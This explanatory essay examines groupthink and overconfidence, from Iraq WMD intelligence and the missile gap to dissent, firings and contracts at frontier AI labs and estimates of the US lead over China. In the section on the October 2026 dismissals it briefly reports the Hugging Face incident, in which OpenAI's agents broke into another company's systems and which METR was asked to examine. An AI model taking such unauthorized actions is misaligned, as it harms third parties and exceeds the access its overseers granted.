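The Senate committee blamed "group think" for leading analysts to treat ambiguous evidence as conclusive and to ignore or play down evidence that Iraq did not have weapons of mass destruction. Britain's Butler inquiry identified the same problem in 2004, according to BASIC, a think tank that works on nuclear weapons. The Senate committee cited a failure to consider alternatives, selective gathering of information, pressure to conform or withhold criticism, and collective rationalization. These match about three of Janis's eight symptoms of groupthink and two of his seven flaws in decision-making, well short of what he required to diagnose it.

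The political scientist Robert Jervis, who led a small team that studied the failure, argues in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010) that the groupthink diagnosis, taken literally, is "simply incorrect". Janis's theory is about small, close-knit groups, but many of the people who worked on Iraq did so in relative isolation, and others worked in large groups whose membership kept changing. They also argued fiercely about the tubes and the drones. Jervis accepts that the committee used the word loosely, to mean a general pressure to conform, and he sees much truth in that broader claim. But he points out that people often agree for good reasons, and he suspects that agreement is as common in intelligence successes as in failures.

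The intelligence services of other countries, including some that opposed the war, also believed that Iraq had active weapons programs. Conformity inside American agencies can't explain that. But the services traded reports with each other, so their judgments were not independent. Curveball, for example, was an informant for German intelligence whose story reached American analysts through two sets of summaries. Hans Blix, who led the UN inspectors in 2002, recalled President Jacques Chirac of France saying that intelligence services "intoxicate each other".

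Jervis's own explanation starts with what everyone believed about Saddam Hussein, Iraq's dictator. Saddam had built chemical weapons, used them against Iran and tried to hide his programs from inspectors. By 2002 he was risking an invasion by refusing to cooperate fully, and active weapons programs seemed the obvious reason. In fact, he had given up his programs and still would not cooperate, but Jervis doubts that this explanation fit the available evidence any better. Nobody proposed it at the time, not even opponents of the war or analysts in the Arab world.

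If Jervis is right, the analysts' belief was reasonable but their certainty was not. He compares the evidence to a case strong enough for a civil suit, where a claim only has to be more likely than not, but too weak for a criminal conviction. An estimate that called Iraqi weapons probable would still have turned out wrong, but members of Congress would have known they were voting on a probability.

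Several mistakes made a plausible belief look certain. After the Gulf War, the agencies were dismayed to find that Iraq's programs were larger than they had thought, and they were determined not to underestimate Saddam again. They also overestimated how many independent informants they had, so they counted some evidence more than once. Curveball's reports fitted what analysts already believed, possibly because he had found his information on the internet. Some analysts took this fit as a sign that he was reliable, and then took his reliability as support for the belief.

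The most damaging mistake was to assume that Iraq was hiding its weapons successfully. One CIA memo took years of fruitless searches by inspectors as a sign that the biological-weapons units were "well hidden". Suppose an analyst thinks there is an 80% chance that Iraq has a program, and inspectors search and find nothing. If she thinks they would miss a real program half the time, her estimate should fall to

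(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1) ≈ 67%,

and a second empty search should bring it down to 50%. If she thinks Iraq is so good at deception that inspectors would miss a real program 95% of the time, two empty searches lower her estimate only from 80% to 78%. Her reasoning is correct in both cases, but in the second one almost nothing the inspectors do can change her mind. That is reasonable only if she has good evidence that Iraq is so good at hiding things. In Jervis's view, the agencies had treated it as a fact and never tested it.

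The Senate committee found no evidence that political pressure, which many people have blamed, changed the agencies' judgments on weapons, and Jervis largely agrees. The agencies resisted strong pressure to say that Iraq was working with al-Qaeda, and many of their mistaken beliefs about weapons predated the push for war. But he thinks the political atmosphere encouraged too much certainty, especially as the war approached. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002, found no weapons and saw the aluminum tubes being made into rockets. The agencies did not reassess their estimate, probably because by then they could see that the war would go ahead anyway.

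### The missile gap

American agencies had made a similar mistake about Soviet missiles more than forty years earlier. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on the same type of rocket. American experts began to fear a "missile gap", in which the Soviets would have many more ICBMs than the United States. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

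| Date of US estimate | Soviet ICBM force |
|---|---|
| August 1958 | Could reach 100 about a year after the first deployment, expected in 1959, and 500 a year or two later |
| August 1960 | By mid-1961, 150 according to the CIA's director, 200 according to the Air Force, and 50 according to the Army and Navy |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 launchers |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers |

The number fell so sharply in 1961 because of photographs from Corona, the first American spy satellites. Corona first returned film in August 1960, and by September 1961 its pictures covered enough of the Soviet Union for analysts to rule out many suspected missile bases. Even the new figure was probably too high. Historians now think the Soviets had only about four launch pads ready for their first ICBMs, so the missile gap was in America's favor.

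The agencies disagreed openly. In 1960 every service put its own estimate on record, and the highest was four times the lowest. Yet even the lowest, from the Army and Navy, was at least twice what the satellites showed. The Air Force, which gave the highest estimate, wanted money for bombers and missiles, and the Army and Navy were competing with it for that money. Self-interest explains the differences more simply than groupthink does.

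The overestimate of Soviet missiles was easier to excuse than the mistake about Iraq. Before Corona, American U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, so their failure to find missile bases proved little. Analysts also based their early figures on what Soviet factories could build, because they did not know what Soviet leaders had decided to build. That was a sensible way to plan for the worst. But people who repeated the figures in public often changed "could have" to "will have", much as the Iraq estimate later presented suspicion as fact.

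### Too sure without being too hopeful

In both cases the agencies overrated an adversary. The experts who believed in the missile gap were too sure of a pessimistic judgment. They thought their own country was behind when it was ahead, which is the opposite of overplacement. RAND's *A Perilous Dialogue of Pessimists* (2004) suggests that the mistake about Iraq came partly from intelligence analysts' natural tendency to stress the downside of any risk and policymakers' preference for stressing this one.

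Analysts have good reason to worry more about missing a threat than about raising a false alarm. If a missed threat is ten times as bad as a false alarm, it makes sense to sound the alarm whenever the chance of a real threat is above 1 in 11. This can justify preparing for an unlikely danger, but not telling a president that the danger is certain, because the president may be weighing it against another danger, such as the harm a war would do.

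The agencies sometimes err toward optimism rather than fear. In the late 1960s they underestimated how many ICBMs the Soviet Union would build. Complaints about this helped lead to the Team B exercise of 1976, in which outside experts challenged the CIA's estimates. The CIA was also much too hopeful about the Bay of Pigs invasion, where the officials who estimated the chances of success were running the operation themselves.

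The war in Iraq involved both kinds of mistake. The intelligence agencies exaggerated Iraq's weapons, and senior members of the Bush administration underestimated the difficulty of occupying the country. Friedman writes that these officials made little systematic effort to assess the long-term risks and assumed that the US military could easily stabilize Iraq. The agencies had warned them that this was unlikely to be easy. In a later review for the CIA, its former deputy director Richard Kerr called the agencies' work on Iraq after Saddam "particularly insightful".

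These cases suggest that officials tend to be too hopeful about operations they run or have already decided on, and too fearful about adversaries whose secrets they are trying to guess. A few famous failures can't establish this as a rule. If it holds, a state AI program could make both mistakes, because its officials would have to judge a rival's secret work as well as their own. They could rush because they were too sure the rival was ahead, even if they judged their own models accurately.

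### Who is able to object

Classification restricts a secret to people with a security clearance, and compartments restrict it further to those who need it for their work. Both protect informants and keep adversaries from learning what a government knows, but they also reduce the number of people who could notice a mistake.

Suppose a report contains a serious error, and each expert who reads it has a 2% chance of noticing the error and saying so. If 200 experts read it independently, the chance that at least one objects is

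1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 98%.

If only ten experts have permission to read the report, the chance is 18%. Readers can't tell from a lack of objections whether 200 experts have checked the report or only ten.

Something like this happened while the agencies were drafting the Iraq estimate. The officials in charge received reports from a highly placed source, apparently Iraq's foreign minister, that were too sensitive to share with ordinary analysts. Accounts differ on what the source said, but Jervis writes that the officials took it as powerful confirmation. The analysts who could have compared the reports with other evidence never saw them, although they probably sensed that their superiors had become more confident.

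Compartmentalization also kept analysts from seeing how weak some of the evidence was. To protect informants, the CIA's operations staff removed identifying details from the reports it gave analysts, and described the same informant differently from one report to the next. As a result, analysts mistook one informant for several. In some cases they did not know that the CIA already considered an informant a fabricator.

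People may also defer to those they know have access to more secrets. A senior military intelligence official said that analysts felt unable to argue when Vice President Dick Cheney said he was sure about Iraq, because they thought someone that senior had probably seen things they had not. Cheney had seen more than they had, but much of it was wrong. Kennedy had made the same assumption about his military and intelligence advisers before the Bay of Pigs.

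John Hamre, a former deputy secretary of defense, told Congress in 2004 that the tendency to groupthink was "inherent in our system". beSpacific's *"Groupthink" Now Questioned in Reporting of WMD Issue* quotes him explaining that the intelligence community is still relatively small and isolated, and necessarily preoccupied with protecting its sources and methods. Divisions within the community can matter as much as its isolation. Kerr's review found that specialists on Iraq's weapons and on its politics had worked largely apart. A political specialist might have asked why Saddam was risking his own overthrow, and Jervis thinks that question could have prompted useful doubts.

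But secrecy can't be the whole explanation. Outsiders who had seen no secrets also believed that Iraq had weapons. The Energy Department's experts had access to the evidence on the tubes and objected to it, but they lost the argument.

Secrecy can also keep a government from correcting other people's mistakes. By 1960 President Dwight Eisenhower doubted there was a missile gap, partly because the U-2 flights had found so little evidence of one. He did not want to reveal what the photographs showed, so he could not use them to rebut John F. Kennedy's claims of a gap. Kennedy's secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, told reporters within weeks of taking office that he had found no gap, and the White House quickly disowned the remark.

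## Is dissent suppressed inside frontier AI labs?

Employees of frontier labs criticize their companies in public more freely than most of Kennedy's advisers objected to the Bay of Pigs invasion in private. But several employees have lost their jobs in disputed circumstances, and some labs have used contracts to stop employees from criticizing them even after leaving.

Whether silence makes a lab overconfident depends on where people keep quiet. An engineer who doesn't voice her doubts in a meeting leaves her colleagues surer than they should be, as Arthur Schlesinger did in 1961 when the White House was planning the Bay of Pigs invasion. If she objects in the meeting but can't talk about it outside, her colleagues have heard her and only the public hasn't. That isn't groupthink, but it can still do harm, because outsiders can't press the lab to fix a problem they don't know about.

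### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "right to warn"

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that OpenAI was asking departing employees to sign a secret promise not to criticize it, and that people who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI then said it would not take shares from anyone who refused to sign.

The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published a letter asking for a "right to warn" the public about AI. The Hill reported that six of them signed anonymously. According to Engadget, the signatories asked companies not to retaliate against people who raise safety concerns, to support an anonymous way of alerting regulators and the public, to allow open criticism, and to drop non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticizing the company. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from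 raising concerns "except to the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". So they could speak up at work, but had no one else to turn to if their employer ignored them.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" at the company on people trying to publish research about the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most valuable work better than people. He also thought OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what researchers could publish. He suspected that many safety researchers had left because they thought OpenAI was close to AGI and not ready for it, but he was guessing at their reasons.

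OpenAI had fired two researchers that spring for allegedly leaking information, as Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. One was Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on a safety team. In Aschenbrenner's account, which the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz summarizes in *OpenAI #8*, he had shared a planning memo with outside researchers six months earlier, after removing the confidential parts. He said the only confidential information OpenAI pointed to was a line about planning for AGI in 2027 or 2028, which the company had already discussed in public.

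In a similar dispute in early 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had opposed a plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica, according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false".

### Three dismissals in October 2026

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI said it had parted ways with three employees who had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. The three, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI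 had asked to examine the incident independently.

The three gave different accounts of what OpenAI had told them, collected in Forlini's (2026) *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Korbak said the company told him, only orally, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. She replied that the company had given her access for recruiting, and that its IT staff had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni said a manager accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups and implied that he had leaked company secrets, which he denied.

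OpenAI told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no details. In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company said each of the three fired employees had broken its rules more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

The three employees OpenAI fired had been speaking openly for weeks. On September 10, Balesni posted that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. The next day, Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). He was fired three weeks later. The timing looks suspicious, but OpenAI's researchers regularly clash with executives in public, so the company had many other targets if it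 wanted to punish criticism as such.

OpenAI has fired safety staff at least three times for a stated reason other than dissent, and each time people it fired have disputed the reason. The company may have used its rules as a pretext, or safety researchers may break information rules more often than their colleagues because their work involves talking to outsiders. To tell which, an investigator would need to know how OpenAI treated people who broke the same rules but had never criticized it. If one of them showed a similar memo to a friend at another company and got only a warning, the safety researchers would have a strong case that the rules were a pretext.

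The dismissals can frighten other employees, whatever the motive. An employee who knows that a colleague was fired for copying a particular file can avoid copying files. If she knows only that he "mishandled sensitive information" and often talked to METR, she may talk to METR less.

The three wrote in a joint letter on October 8 that their dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak up and "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past". An unnamed research leader at OpenAI replied in an internal memo that the company strongly agreed with their recommendations, which included continuing to work with outside evaluators. The leader also wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

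### Google DeepMind's contracts

Google's disputes with its researchers have been less public, possibly in part because of its contracts. In November 2026 the Washington Post reported that DeepMind staff were protesting a non-disparagement clause that applies even after they leave. Many had signed it as a condition of employment, according to *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026). Dozens of employees joined an internal discussion of the clause, and some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*.

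Google told the Post that it did not plan to enforce the clause against people who had left. According to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*, the company has started leaving the clause out of new contracts but has not changed the old ones. One employee said that if Google can't enforce the clause, its purpose must be to intimidate people.

The protest is evidence that DeepMind's staff can object to their employer at work, at least about contracts. Outsiders don't know whether they object as freely to plans to release a model. Google was also moving its 90-person AI responsibility team out of DeepMind and into its global affairs division, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. Critics feared that the team would lose access and independence. If they are right, fewer warnings could reach DeepMind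 even if nobody silences the people who give them, much as NASA's hierarchy kept warnings about the O-rings from the people in charge.

The number of public critics is a poor measure of how a lab treats dissent. Suppose 40% of one lab's staff are worried about safety but only a quarter of those dare to say so, while at another lab only 10% are worried and all of them say so. An outsider would hear from 10% of the staff in both cases. DeepMind may have fewer public critics than OpenAI because its staff are more satisfied or because more of them have signed away the right to complain.

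### What it costs to speak

Labs pay much of their staff's wages in shares that vest, meaning that employees come to own them gradually over several years. Anyone who leaves early loses the rest. Suppose an engineer has $2 million in unvested shares and thinks that criticizing a release in public would raise her chance of dismissal by five percentage points. Her expected loss is

0.05 × $2,000,000 = $100,000.

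If an employee expects to lose $100,000 by objecting to a decision, and thinks she has a 1% chance of changing it, objecting makes sense for her only if she values the change at more than $10 million. This can keep employees quiet even if the lab threatens no one.

If a hundred engineers object together, each faces less risk than one who objects alone, because the lab can't easily replace them all. Each one's added risk of dismissal might be only a tenth of a percentage point, an expected loss of $2,000. If together they have a 20% chance of succeeding, objecting is worthwhile for anyone who values the change at more than $10,000. But each would prefer others to go first, so they may all stay silent even if most of them agree with the objection.

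In an October 2026 survey by Movchan Agency, a marketing agency, 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet in a meeting about a concern because speaking up felt professionally risky. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reports that 42% of those asked why feared being blacklisted in the industry and 40% feared losing shares. "AI workers" includes far more people than the staff of a few frontier labs, so the 82% figure can't be applied to any of those labs. The question also covered concerns about a product's accuracy and capabilities as well as its safety, and people could answer yes if they had kept quiet just once in their career.

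If these workers answered honestly, they still had doubts but feared punishment for voicing them, which Janis distinguished from groupthink. Nearly one in four said their company exaggerated what its AI could do. Such fear can still make leaders overconfident, because they hear fewer objections than their staff have.

The most sought-after researchers have much less to fear from speaking out. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, Curi (2026) describes pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, favorable vesting schedules and great freedom to post on social media. A company that badly needs such people has to tolerate their opinions. Well-known researchers may therefore lead outsiders to overestimate how freely a junior engineer can speak.

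### Researchers against executives

Some of these researchers have changed what their companies do. Curi reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group after researchers openly criticized it. Employees also say they helped move OpenAI away from resisting regulation and toward working with state lawmakers. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a California bill requiring independent audits. A source close to the Trump administration complained that the researchers had "neutered" the company.

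The researchers may be claiming too much credit. People close to the companies told Curi that executives also adapted because the public was turning against AI and some regulation had begun to look inevitable. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company welcomed internal debate, but that its policies ultimately depended on how quickly its technology was advancing. New York Assemblymember Alex Bores has accused OpenAI of working to weaken or defeat audit requirements in other states, including Massachusetts.

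More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published on July 28. It warned that AI research could soon be automated and speed up beyond anyone's ability to control the results. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace" such research. They did not ask any company to slow down, and wrote that competition put each company under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

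Although the petition is strong evidence of worry, it does little to show that labs tolerate dissent, because their leaders agreed with it. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and two of his co-founders signed it. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Even with their bosses' support, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories (24%) withheld their names, according to a copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026), though some may have been avoiding online abuse rather than trouble at work. Six of the 13 signatories of the 2024 letter had also stayed anonymous.

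Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September was a clearer challenge. Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI, wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him about the danger. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10% and wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning a way to ensure that AI far more capable than humans does what people want. He also believed Anthropic was trying its best. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported his comments alongside those of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who thought no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer.

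One of Kennedy's advisers probably could not have publicly endorsed a colleague's resignation letter and kept his job. These exchanges made it clear that Anthropic's staff did not all agree, so the illusion of unanimity, one of Janis's symptoms of groupthink, was absent.

Axios reported on November 24 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

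Six days later, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the decision. The delay might have been a response to the staff's fears, but companies also delay models for other reasons, and the dates alone are not enough to establish the cause.

### How a company can be more reckless than its staff

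Even when employees can disagree openly, their company may not act on what they say. Suppose a lab can either move slowly, with a 10% chance of going bankrupt, or race ahead, with a 5% chance of an accident that destroys the world. Bankruptcy and the accident would each wipe out the shareholders' investment, so shareholders who care only about money would prefer to race. Nearly all of the employees would presumably rather risk bankruptcy.

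An AI lab might race ahead despite the risk of accidents, even if nobody in it is malicious and everyone is free to object. It may hire people who worry less about accidents, or who worry but enjoy the work. Employees who object may quit one at a time, and the lab can replace them. Perhaps only one team knows how large the risk is. One OpenAI employee has written publicly that many people who fear extinction from AI refuse to join the company, and that those who left mostly did so because they felt sidelined or unhappy, not because they were fired. The same employee thinks most of the staff have no strong beliefs about the future of AI, just as most people at Amazon have none about delivery drones.

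A lab may have many critics and still lose them steadily. The public learned something from Coxon's departure, but Anthropic lost an internal critic. Nolan reports that in November Coxon joined more than 100 demonstrators outside the company's headquarters to demand a ban on AI systems that build their own successors.

Employees who think their company takes too many risks may still want it to survive. They may believe that a bankrupt lab would leave the field to less responsible competitors, or that a rich one can afford more safety research and has more influence over policy. This is sensible if the company is better than the one that would replace it. But people at several labs believe their own employer is the better one, so some of them must be wrong.

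### Companies founded on distrust

Distrust of another lab's leaders helped create several of the leading AI companies. In a 2015 email made public through a lawsuit, Altman told Elon Musk that if someone was going to build powerful AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They founded OpenAI with others later that year. In 2021 seven OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, left to start Anthropic. Former employees told Nolan that the group thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such powerful technology. Some also mentioned personal conflict between Dario Amodei and Altman. Musk, by then a critic of OpenAI, started xAI in 2023.

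Each founder could have been right about the company he was leaving or competing against. But each new company added a competitor, and at most one company can be the safest. If staff at three labs were each 80% sure that their own lab was the safest, at least some of them would be overconfident. Overrating one's own lab relative to others in this way is called overplacement, and it can occur even in a group that judges the dangers of AI accurately.

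Anthropic has been accused of merely joining the race, but a spokesperson told Nolan that the company has tried to start "a race to the top on safety" by showing that a lab can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, and by getting companies to compete on safety. If customers, regulators and talented researchers prefer the more careful lab, its rivals have a reason to copy it. On this argument, Anthropic has to be near the front of the field, since a lab with weak models would have few customers and little influence.

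Some evidence suggests that rivals copy Anthropic. According to NPR, Altman said in September 2026 that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. But rivals also match each other's speed. Coxon thought Anthropic and OpenAI were racing toward systems that would be hard or impossible to control. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed".

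To illustrate their disagreement with invented numbers, suppose the existing labs have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if one of them builds a decisive system first. Suppose also that a new lab would be twice as careful and would have a one-in-three chance of building it first.

| What the new lab does to the field | Risk if it is first | Risk if a rival is first | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
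| It never enters | – | 20% | 20% |
| It enters and changes nothing else | 10% | 20% | 16.7% |
| It enters, and a faster race raises every lab's risk by a quarter | 12.5% | 25% | 20.8% |
| The race is faster, but rivals also copy its methods and cut their risk by a quarter | 12.5% | 18.75% | 16.7% |

Being more careful than its rivals is not enough to justify entering the race. In this example, the new lab makes the world safer only if it raises everyone's risk by less than a fifth or persuades its rivals to improve. If it is in fact no more careful than they are, and it speeds up the race without improving their methods, the overall risk would rise to 25%. Its founders would be judging all of this themselves, and they would have chosen the work partly because they thought they would do it well.

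### A philosopher joins Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had studied AI risk for years at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) why he was joining Anthropic. He thought the technology Anthropic and its competitors were building had a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future. He also believed that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that no private company should be allowed to impose such a risk on everyone.

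Carlsmith joined anyway, to help write the document that describes how Anthropic's AI, Claude, should behave. He thought Anthropic was probably good for the world on balance, because a leading lab can do useful things that others can't, such as study alarming behavior in the most advanced models and show competitors better ways to test for danger. He also felt worse about the AI industry when he imagined it without Anthropic. He admitted he was less sure of this than he would like, and he was wary of counting on Anthropic to do the right thing when that would badly hurt its business.

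His reasoning contradicts the idea that people build dangerous AI only because they underrate the danger. He argued that the benefits of superintelligence, such as medical advances, did not currently justify the risk, and that the only acceptable reason to try to build it was that someone else might do so otherwise. He said a wiser and better-coordinated world would not allow any company to try.

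Carlsmith also foresaw that working at Anthropic might change his mind for bad reasons. He called the company "maybe-echo-chamber-y" and planned to keep talking to people with other views. Since he had published many of his opinions before joining, anyone can compare them with what he says later. He negotiated freedom to write about AI without the company's approval, except when writing about his work there. But he would not promise to distrust any new agreement with his colleagues, because he might learn something that justified agreeing with them.

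He expected the shares to be another possible source of bias. An employee with shares loses money if she persuades the company to give up a profitable but dangerous product. Some Anthropic employees have pledged part of their shares to charity, and the company adds to the gift. This makes greed a less likely explanation for their views, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest. An employee who plans to give away $5 million has an unselfish reason to want Anthropic's share price to rise, and she may trust that motive more easily than a selfish one.

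Carlsmith also worried that Anthropic was hiring too many of the people who work on AI safety, which could produce groupthink and make people in the field less willing to criticize the company. He acknowledged that joining the company himself added to the problem.

### Which of Janis's conditions the labs meet

| Janis's condition | Evidence from the labs | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| A cohesive group | Thousands of employees, with open disputes; small leadership groups may be closer | Not by whole companies |
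| Little contact with outsiders | Secret work and restrictive contracts, but also public arguments and outside evaluators | Partly |
| A leader who pushes one option | Leaders committed to building frontier AI, though several want the whole field to slow down | Yes, on whether to build |
| No methodical procedures | Tests before release; OpenAI cancelled a model, Astra 6.1, in September 2026 | Mostly not |
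| Similar members | Most early Anthropic staff came from AI safety; it now has over 5,000 employees | Less than before |
| Outside threat and little hope of a better plan | Each lab expects its rivals to continue if it stops | Yes |
| Recent failure | The Hugging Face incident | Yes, at OpenAI |

The labs clearly meet Janis's conditions about stress, but research on his theory found that stress and recent failure did little to explain bad decisions, and that leadership mattered more. A lab's chief executive doesn't have to announce at a meeting that the company should keep building advanced AI, because everyone knew that when they applied. An employee can argue about when to release a model, but if she proposes closing the company, she is rejecting the reason it exists. President Johnson allowed Bill Moyers similarly limited freedom to dissent over Vietnam.

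Belief in the group's own morality is the clearest of Janis's eight groupthink symptoms at the labs. Self-censorship exists too, but nobody has measured it well at a frontier lab. The labs lack the illusion of unanimity, and a company whose leaders warn that its product might kill everyone shows little illusion of invulnerability. Janis required "practically all" of the symptoms, and the labs show far fewer.

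A small group at the top of a lab could still fit his description much better than the company as a whole. Anthropic's founders left a previous employer together over a shared conviction, and that kind of history makes people close. Some early emails among OpenAI's leaders have become public, but they don't show how either company's executives now decide whether to release a model.

### What open dissent has changed

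Dissent has accompanied changes in labs' political spending, the laws they support and how fast they train models. The leading labs are all still trying to build the most capable AI. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Amodei supports slowing the whole field, but his company still plans to train the model in January.

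Most of the dissent has been about how dangerous AI is, and such warnings do not count against the belief that one's own lab should build it first. If AI might kill everyone, it matters even more that the most careful people are in charge, and staff who joined a lab for that reason already think they are those people. Hubinger could therefore agree with Coxon about the risk and stay at Anthropic, and Carlsmith could join a company doing this work while believing that no company should.

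This belief isn't necessarily overconfident. If a lab's rivals would continue without it and are less careful, stopping could make a catastrophe more likely. *Pacing the Frontier* assumes that no company can realistically slow down alone, and its signatories include people who wanted a slowdown. To persuade a lab's leaders, critics would have to argue that its methods are no safer than its competitors', that its presence speeds up its competitors, or that they would slow down if it did. Staff can tell their leaders a lot about their own lab's methods, but they know much less about what its rivals are doing or how those rivals would respond.

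## Do governments and labs inflate each other's confidence about winning?

Governments rely on labs to learn who is ahead, but labs know far less about their rivals than about themselves. In 2024, before releasing its first model that reasons through a problem in steps before answering, OpenAI told senior US officials, including some at the National Security Council and the Department of Energy, that it thought its competitors were four to six months behind. The Chinese company DeepSeek took five months to replicate that kind of reasoning.

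At a conference in June 2025, OpenAI's Katrina Mulligan described the briefing, according to The Washington Times (2025). The estimate of the lead was about right, but OpenAI had not expected a Chinese lab to catch up first. An official who heard the estimate could easily have assumed that China was more than six months behind. However, Mulligan gave this account after the outcome was known, and one good estimate is weak evidence of how well a company judges its rivals.

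As a supplier, OpenAI also stood to benefit if the government thought it was ahead. NPR's *Q&A* reported that in January 2025 the company announced it would supply models to the US National Laboratories, which the Department of Energy runs. OpenAI had briefed the department, but the briefing doesn't seem to have exaggerated the company's lead.

### Estimates of the American lead

Soon after DeepSeek released its reasoning model, R1, David Sacks, then the White House's AI "czar", estimated in Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race* that the US was three to six months ahead. He reasoned that R1 was comparable to OpenAI's o1, which had come out about four months earlier.

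Others have given similar figures since.

| Date | Who | Position | Estimated lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | OpenAI | Briefing US officials | 4 to 6 months over its competitors |
| January 2025 | David Sacks | White House adviser and technology investor | 3 to 6 months over China |
| Summer 2026 | Tarun Chhabra | Head of national security policy, Anthropic | 6 to 9 months over China |
| Summer 2026 | Sasha Baker | Head of national security policy, OpenAI | About 6 months over China |
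| October 2026 | Jake Sullivan | Harvard teacher, former national security adviser | About 6 months over China |

Chhabra and Baker gave their estimates in *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, a podcast from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute. Sullivan gave his at a Harvard forum, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). Volz and Metz wrote in September that Western experts generally put the lead at around six months (*In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge*, 2026).

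The estimates have not grown much as they passed between labs and officials. If the two groups were inflating each other's confidence, the later figures should be much higher than the early ones. Only Chhabra's estimate is clearly higher than Sacks's, and the two men were describing different years.

Their agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the people giving the estimates know each other. Chhabra and Baker both served on Joe Biden's National Security Council staff, where Sullivan was national security adviser. The podcast's host, Colin Kahl, had been Baker's boss at the Pentagon and introduced his guests as "good friends and former colleagues". If they formed their views from the same conversations and the same model releases, their estimates aren't independent. But Baker and Chhabra work for competing companies, and Sacks served a president from the other party, so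 friendship can't explain all of the agreement.

Release dates are an imperfect measure of a lead because labs wait different lengths of time before releasing a model. Suppose an American lab finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and a Chinese lab finishes an equally good one in September and releases it in October. The releases are six months apart, but the American lab was eight months ahead. If the Chinese lab had waited longer than the American one, the gap between releases would exaggerate the lead instead. An official who sees only the release dates can't tell which has happened, and neither can a lab, because it knows its own delay but not its rival's.

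Governments have begun to test models themselves, which makes them less dependent on the companies' claims. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it claimed the model was comparable to the best American ones. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire, a fellow there, contrasted that claim with a joint assessment by the US and British governments. Such tests can measure only what released models can do.

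### How a company's suspicion became policy

The clearest example of a claim passing from labs to officials and back concerns distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In January 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft were investigating whether DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. Sacks repeated the charge without detailing OpenAI's evidence, and predicted that companies would soon act to slow down "copycat models" (Fortune, 2025).

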